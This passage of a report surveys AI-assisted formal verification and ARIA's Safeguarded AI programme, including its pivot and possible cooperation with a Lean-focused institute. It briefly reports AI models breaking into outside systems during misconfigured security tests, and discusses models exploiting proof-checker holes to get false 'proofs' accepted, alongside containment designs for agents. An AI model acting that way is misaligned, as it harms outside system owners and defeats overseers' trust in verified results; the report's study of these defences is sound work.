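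Dafny and Verus leave most of the proof work to an automated solver, so the model only has to supply hints. In Lean, the model has to construct the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did worse in Lean mainly because their Lean training had consisted of mathematics, with little code verification. A person writing Lean also sees the state of the proof after every step, while the models saw it only a few times per task. Verus is harder than Dafny because it uses Rust's fixed-size number types, so a proof must show, for example, that a sum never gets too large for its type. A finished Lean proof is easier to trust than a Dafny proof because Lean's small kernel checks it, while accepting a Dafny proof means trusting a large and complicated solver.

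The team inspected a sample of the successful answers by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that were poorly translated from another language. The proofs in these cases were valid, but the answers solved a different problem from the one the benchmark's builders intended.

On an older set of 782 Dafny tasks, where the program already exists and only the proof is missing, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% a little over a year later. The models in the table are now several generations old, so their scores are best treated as a lower bound on what current models can do.

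### From short tasks to working software

By early 2026, AI systems were proving things about software that people use. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, reports an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean. Morrison had Claude, with little guidance, convert the widely used compression library zlib into Lean. Claude wrote a readable version, ran it against zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original.

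The first version of this theorem applied only to data smaller than one gigabyte, a limit Claude picked because it made the proof easier. In slides from June, Lean's developers (2026) show a version without the fixed limit. It requires only that the user allow enough room for the output.

This theorem does not prove that files get smaller. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfied the weak specification for sorting. De Moura relies on the test suite for evidence that the new program behaves like the original zlib.

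Kirancodes then tried to break the result in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code had been verified, and let the agent attack it overnight. The agent ran the program about 106 million times on deliberately strange inputs. It found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code, only the bugs in Lean's runtime and in the archive reader, which the proofs did not cover. The runtime failed on a 156-byte file that listed the size of its data as nearly 2^64 bytes. When the runtime added 24 to that size, the sum wrapped round to 23, so it reserved only 23 bytes for a far larger read.

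The clean result is partly due to the Lean language, which prevents many memory errors even in programs without proofs. But the pattern matches an older test of CompCert, cited by Fisher and colleagues, in which John Regehr's team fed random programs to C compilers and reported 325 bugs. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. After six years of processor time, the team had found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified middle section, although every other compiler it tested had such bugs.

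Estimates of the time saved are rarer. Ilya Sergey, of the National University of Singapore, used Claude to help verify a safety check in Move, a language for financial contracts that run on a blockchain. According to Lean's developers, the 39,000-line project took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI. That would make the work four or five times faster, although nobody repeated it without AI to compare. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies.

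Microsoft engineers are using Lean to verify SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library, as colleagues rewrite it in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, so programmers can keep writing ordinary Rust. Son Ho, who works on the project, said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

SampCert is an example of how mathematicians' libraries can help verify software. It is a set of verified programs that add carefully measured random noise to data, so that analysts can publish statistics without exposing individuals. Amazon runs it in a commercial service. Its proofs use Fourier analysis and the Poisson summation formula, which mathematicians had already formalized in Mathlib for their own purposes.

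### Signal

A much larger test, called Signal Shot, is under way (De Moura 2026, *Lean*, a talk given in Paris). Signal, a messaging service with more than 100 million users, announced the project with the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean organisation on 21 April 2026. They want to verify both Signal's protocol and the Rust code that implements it.

Tegmark's slides put the protocols first, with abstract models of what an attacker can do and what must stay secret. Braga's *PQXDH in Lean* does some of this work by formalising how two Signal users agree on a secret key over a public network. It again borrows an algebraic definition from Mathlib. The security company Cryspen had already proved properties of one new part of Signal's code, which protects messages against future quantum computers. Those proofs run automatically whenever an engineer changes the code, and flag changes that might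 make the program crash. But Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes verification of the whole codebase as "still some distance away".

Slow proof tools are an obstacle to this that better AI will not remove. Andres Erbsen, a verification specialist at Google, designed a small test that exposed the problem. His program sets *a* equal to *b*, then repeatedly doubles *a* and subtracts *b*. After each round, *a* equals *b* again, so the proof is trivial for a person. But with Lean's standard tools, the time needed grew faster than the length of the program. Lean's developers built a new framework whose running time grows in proportion to the program's length, up to a thousand rounds. They say that verifying something as large as Signal would be too slow without it.

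### A disproof in four dimensions

In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in pure mathematics about the shape of spaces.

Two spaces are topologically the same if some one-to-one correspondence between their points is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly the same if some such correspondence is also smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which is smooth. Its inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero because it has a vertical tangent there. The conjecture held that any space topologically the same as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly the same. To refute it, the model needed one exception and a proof that no correspondence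 between that space and the sphere is smooth in both directions.

The release includes a Lean proof of exactly that. A public build report shows that Lean accepted the proof, with only the standard axioms and no missing steps. The Lean proof does not cover all of the papers' results, such as the existence of infinitely many such exceptions. The lead paper reaches its conclusion by a different argument, which uses mathematics that Morrison helped develop before working on Lean. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that this second argument has no Lean proof yet, jokes that it may therefore be nonsense, and invites readers to have their AI systems write one.

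This is far harder mathematics than anything in the proofs about zlib or Signal, but the problem can be stated briefly, using definitions that mathematicians settled long ago. Nobody has settled such definitions for a power grid's controller, so the result supports Dickson's forecast about finding proofs but doesn't resolve his doubts about specification.

### Proofs about neural networks

All the proofs so far concern ordinary programs or mathematics. Proofs about neural networks themselves have covered much smaller systems.

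One approach turns the network into an ordinary program, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, trained small networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Their method looks for a few distinct states in a network's memory, works out the rules for moving between them and writes these rules as Python code. It solved 32 tasks. GPT-4, asked to write programs for the same tasks, solved 30, and the new method solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. A short program was known to exist for all 62 tasks, but nobody knows whether one could do what a language model does.

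*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proved a lower limit on a network's accuracy without changing the network. The work used very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to pick the largest number from a short list. One way to prove such a limit is to run the network on every input. For four numbers between 0 and 63, this takes 64^4 runs, or about 17 million. For a language model reading a thousand words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of runs would have about 4,700 digits.

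The team tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network works, and that more accurate understanding gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was small errors the team could not explain. A proof must assume the worst case for each error, and these worst cases add up. Suppose two parts of a network each produce a number between −1 and 1, and the next part subtracts one from the other. If the proof ignores how the two numbers are related, it can conclude only that the difference lies between −2 and 2, even if the difference is always zero. In a network with many layers, such limits can soon become too loose to be useful.

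Better AI provers alone do not solve this problem, because a prover cannot find a short proof if none exists. For large models, the evidence favours putting proven software around the network, as HACMS did with its camera program.

### Attacks that no proof covers

ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber" attacks, which work only by sending data to a machine. This excludes social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person, as well as misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use revealing a secret. In its call, ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. A proven partition can still limit the damage from some of the excluded attacks, as the helicopter's geofence did with the supplier's malware.

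AI developers have already encountered one of these exclusions. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models broke into outside computer systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. A proof that assumed a sealed test network would not have applied.

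## What ARIA's programme needs and what ICARM could supply

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 with £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Its original plan was to build guaranteed safe AI and then persuade the world to adopt it, not to verify security software. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, directed the programme and was first author of the paper on the guaranteed safe AI framework. The plan has since changed a good deal, and so has the help mathematicians could give.

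### From a gatekeeper to a toolkit

Dalrymple's 2024 design had three parts. One group of researchers would create formal languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Another would develop machine learning that could work in these languages. For example, given a model of an electricity grid and a specification, the AI system would look for a controller and a certificate that it meets the specification. The remaining teams would try the results on real problems. Powerful AI would act on the world only through this system, the "gatekeeper", and ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would build a consensus against deploying it any other way.

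For the machine-learning part, ARIA (2025) planned to spend £1 million on up to five teams while they prepared full proposals, and then to give one organisation £18 million. It never awarded the larger grant. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He already expected to turn down all the applicants when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately. The £18 million went to the formal tools instead.

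The applications part shrank too. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA let these projects finish but cancelled the second round, which would have funded more work on physical systems. In 2026 Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director. Dalrymple became its technical adviser.

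The only original hypothesis that ARIA reports as falsified is that high-risk AI with both useful and harmful applications might not become openly available. The gatekeeper depended heavily on this hypothesis. ARIA had wanted to show that companies could offer AI through an interface much safer than general-purpose chat, but such an interface protects nobody from an attacker who can get an equally capable model elsewhere. In the thesis it published under Ammann in May 2026, ARIA says only that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with software that attackers cannot break into.

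ARIA has kept much of its technical plan. It still wants world models, specifications and certificates, and hopes to certify controllers for physical systems, each with a monitor and a backup. The plan still relies on a small trusted checker.

### The cybersecurity projects

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. It planned for three to six building teams, each with about £2.5–3.5 million and typically two to four people, and one independent team of attackers. The work runs in eight-week cycles. The builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, the attackers try to break it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attackers can watch the builders' work throughout. Teams may keep ownership of their software, but they must publish the specifications and proofs.

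ARIA has since funded eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It still accepts proposals from building teams and reviews them every quarter.

Two of the example targets in the call are smaller versions of the gatekeeper idea. One is a verified output path for an AI system. Every piece of text, request to use a tool or command to a machine would have to pass through a fixed series of checks. The proof would show that no output can bypass the checks, but not that they recognise harmful output. The other target gives each AI agent a set of unforgeable digital tokens, one for every file, tool or network connection it may use. The proof assumes that an attacker has already taken over the agent, and shows that even then it can do only what its tokens allow. Neither specification has to define harm, which makes both feasible but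 limits what they guarantee, since an agent with permission to send email can still send a damaging one.

### Where ICARM's strengths fit

The table ranks the programme's main needs by how well ICARM and the community around Lean could meet them.

| What ARIA's programme needs | What ICARM and its community could offer | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker that withstands attacks by AI | Experts in Lean's logic, and a partly verified checker | Strong |
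| Formal probability and dynamics | Mathlib, and people who know how to extend it | Good for the basics |
| Upkeep of open-source tools after 2027 | Mathlib's experience as a shared library | Good, but indirect |
| People who can write machine-checked proofs | Summer schools and research visits | Partial |
| Specifications that people can audit | Practice in testing definitions | Weak for security |
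| AI that finds proofs | Little that AI companies lack | Little need |

The last row follows from ARIA's decision. If ARIA no longer needs to spend £18 million on machine learning because companies are developing the abilities anyway, it has little reason to seek them from a much smaller mathematics institute.

### A verified kernel

ARIA lists a verified proof-checking kernel among its example targets. It is concerned about AI systems that submit crafted "proofs" of false statements. Training can encourage this, because a model rewarded for every accepted proof is also rewarded for exploiting a hole in the checker. Dalrymple had told ARIA that a trusted kernel's feedback is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. That is true only if the kernel is sound. ARIA's call appeared two months before AI systems helped find the holes in Lean's kernel.

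ARIA wants a theorem that if the kernel accepts a proof of a statement, the statement follows from the axioms. Proving this requires writing down the rules of the logic exactly, then proving that the kernel's code follows them. A separate question is whether the rules are consistent, meaning that they do not allow a proof of False. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency, so any proof of its consistency has to assume something stronger. The compiler also has to turn the verified code into machine code without introducing errors.

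ARIA points to the Candle project, which has done this for HOL Light, a proof assistant with a simpler logic. Candle's kernel is verified, and a verified compiler translates it into machine code. Another project, MetaCoq, has a verified checker for a large part of the logic of Coq, which is closer to Lean's. ARIA's "open frontier" is to do the same for the full logics of Lean 4 and Coq, at a speed suitable for everyday use and with a kernel designed to resist AI attackers.

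Carnegie Mellon is connected to this problem through Mario Carneiro, who wrote the checker Lean4Lean. In his 2019 master's thesis there, he set out the rules of an earlier version of Lean and showed that they are consistent provided that ordinary set theory remains consistent when one adds certain very large infinite sets. For his doctorate there under Avigad, he designed a small proof checker whose correctness could be proved down to the machine code. Lean4Lean addresses the problem for the current version of Lean, though its proofs cover only parts of the kernel.

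A finished version would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when Kumar showed that a single proof could get past both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda. If the second checker had been fully verified, an attacker would have had to find a flaw outside the verified code, such as in the hardware or in the program that passes proofs to the checker. A verified checker could help even if it was too slow for everyday use, since people would need it only for the final check.

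The kernel also suits logicians because its specification is almost entirely mathematical. Writing it requires no judgement about what counts as harm and no knowledge of how criminals operate, since an attacker can only submit a proof. Mathematicians rely on the same kernel, so verifying it would fit ICARM's mission, but ICARM has announced no project to do so. Carnegie Mellon's advantage lies mostly in the few people who know the subject, and Carneiro has since moved to Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

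### Libraries for chance and change

ARIA wants its tools to handle various certificates, including functions called supermartingales. It also funds a team at the University of Birmingham, under Mirco Giacobbe, to develop these functions. Supermartingales are an example of how a library of pure mathematics could support a safety proof.

Suppose a grid controller runs in random conditions, and let *x*ₜ be the state of the grid at step *t*. The certificate is a function *V* that gives every state a number, zero or greater, somewhat like a danger score. It has to meet two conditions:

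- *V* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state, the expected value of *V* after the next step is no higher than its present value.

It follows that

chance of ever reaching an unsafe state ≤ *V*(*x*₀)

where *x*₀ is the starting state. If *V* starts at 0.001, the grid has at most one chance in a thousand of ever becoming unsafe, however long it runs. Gambling gives the intuition. Someone who starts with £1 and plays games that are never in their favour has at most one chance in a thousand of ever reaching £1,000.

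An AI system can train a neural network to serve as *V*, and a checker then has to confirm that it meets the two conditions. The proof that the conditions imply the bound is the same every time, so mathematicians need to write it only once. Mathlib already defines supermartingales and contains the optional stopping theorem, from which the bound follows. Checking the conditions is usually harder. The check has to cover every state of a particular grid model, and Mathlib does not supply it.

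Mathlib also has basic results on differential equations, which describe continuous change. One of them, Grönwall's inequality, limits how far a real system can drift from its model. Suppose the model's rate of change is always within ε of the true rate, and that small differences between two states grow at a rate of at most *K*. If the model and the system start in the same state, then after time *t* they differ by no more than

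(ε / *K*) × (e^(*Kt*) − 1).

With ε = 0.01 and *K* = 1 per second, the limit is about 0.017 after one second and 1.47 after five. A limit that grows this fast is informative only over short periods. Engineers can use the inequality only if they know ε, which they have to get from measurements.

Beyond these basics, ARIA wants to model systems that change continuously and at random, with possible applications including weather, epidemics and aircraft. Random change in continuous time requires stochastic calculus, and weather models use partial differential equations (PDEs). Mathlib covered little of either subject when ICARM held its workshop on PDEs in October 2025. The workshop paired specialists with experienced Lean users, a method that would also suit control theory.

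### People and specifications

Eight projects with two to four people each would employ 16 to 32 people, roughly as many as attend one ICARM summer school. The field is so small that a few participants moving into verification would make a noticeable difference. But two weeks of Lean training would not qualify them for the jobs, because ARIA asks for experience in security and systems engineering as well as formal methods, and wants teams that have already delivered substantial software.

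One of its example targets, SSH, shows why. SSH is the standard way to log in to a distant server, and in 2024 researchers reported a flaw in a widely used SSH program that could give an attacker complete control of a machine. The flaw was that an internal alarm could interrupt the program halfway through an operation that was unsafe to interrupt. A mathematician might naturally specify the program as a function from incoming messages to replies, but that specification leaves out interruptions, so the program could have been proved to meet it and still had the flaw. ARIA's version covers "any interleaving of concurrent events", wording that comes from knowing how such programs fail.

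Mathematicians have a helpful habit of testing a formal definition by proving simple facts that ought to follow from it. To test the weak specification for sorting, someone might try to prove that the output is as long as the input. The proof would fail because the empty-list program meets the specification, and the failure would reveal the missing condition. ARIA wants tools that find such counterexamples and hidden assumptions, because once AI systems write the proofs, people's trust rests mainly on the specifications.

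This method finds a mistake only if somebody thinks of the right test, and outside mathematics that takes knowledge of the field. For example, ARIA says that before modelling pharmaceutical supply chains, the SAILS team it funds interviewed more than 80 people who work in them. ARIA also funds research on how to combine the views of people who disagree about acceptable risks, and formalising mathematics does little to prepare anyone for that work.

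### Obstacles to a partnership

ARIA is building much of its own infrastructure. It set aside £14.2 million for a new platform and its interfaces, well over twice ICARM's budget. ARIA argues that existing proof systems suit people and that large numbers of AI agents need something different. Its platform would store models and proofs as structured data instead of text files, let each agent work on its own copy, save only theorems with valid proofs, and check many proofs in parallel. A new checker would not have been tested by years of use and attack, as Lean's kernel has, and code designed for speed and parallel checking is usually harder to verify.

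The theory behind the platform is also specialised, because ARIA is relying on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the relations between them and how those relations combine. ARIA hopes this will let engineers join a model of a generator to a model of the weather even when the two use different mathematical languages. At least nine of the 22 theory projects on ARIA's list have category theory or its tools in their titles. Mathlib has a large category-theory library, but its theorems are written in Lean, and ARIA's teams would have to translate them for a platform that uses a different language.

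The two sides also value different things in a proof. The sphere-packing team wanted an argument that people could learn from, while ARIA mainly needs evidence that a component is secure. Their needs will become more alike over time, because ARIA hopes to verify software that engineers will keep changing, and those engineers will need proofs they can repair. Mathlib's community has long experience repairing proofs, since every change to a basic definition can break proofs elsewhere in the library. ARIA lists the upkeep of its open-source tools after 2027 among its unsolved problems, including documentation, standards and a community of contributors. It may be able to learn more from Mathlib about this upkeep than about anything else, at very little cost.

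Funding rules make formal cooperation harder. The cybersecurity call excludes projects that only build tools, so a proposal to extend Mathlib's probability library would be ineligible, although a verified kernel would qualify as one of ARIA's targets. ARIA also normally requires more than half of a project's costs and staff time to be in the UK, while ICARM wants its visiting research teams to be mostly US-based. ARIA makes exceptions for uniquely qualified teams, and its theory projects include groups in Pisa and Tallinn and one shared between University College London and Cornell. A small group with rare knowledge of Lean's logic could make a good case for an exception.

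### Routes that need no partnership

ARIA's teams can use most of what ICARM produces without any agreement. Lean and Mathlib are open source, so a team in Britain can use a theorem as soon as someone in Pittsburgh adds it to Mathlib, much as SampCert's developers used Mathlib's Fourier analysis. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is also bringing Lean into security through the Signal project.

There are personal links too. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has seventeen authors. One of them, Alessandro Abate, heads an ARIA project at Oxford on certifying AI agents. Another, Ding Zhao, is an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles and robots. Zhao is not among ICARM's leaders, but he would be an obvious person to bring its mathematicians together with engineers on a problem such as bounding how far a robot drifts from its model. That would require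 no change to ICARM's mission, since its PDE workshop already dealt with this kind of mathematics.
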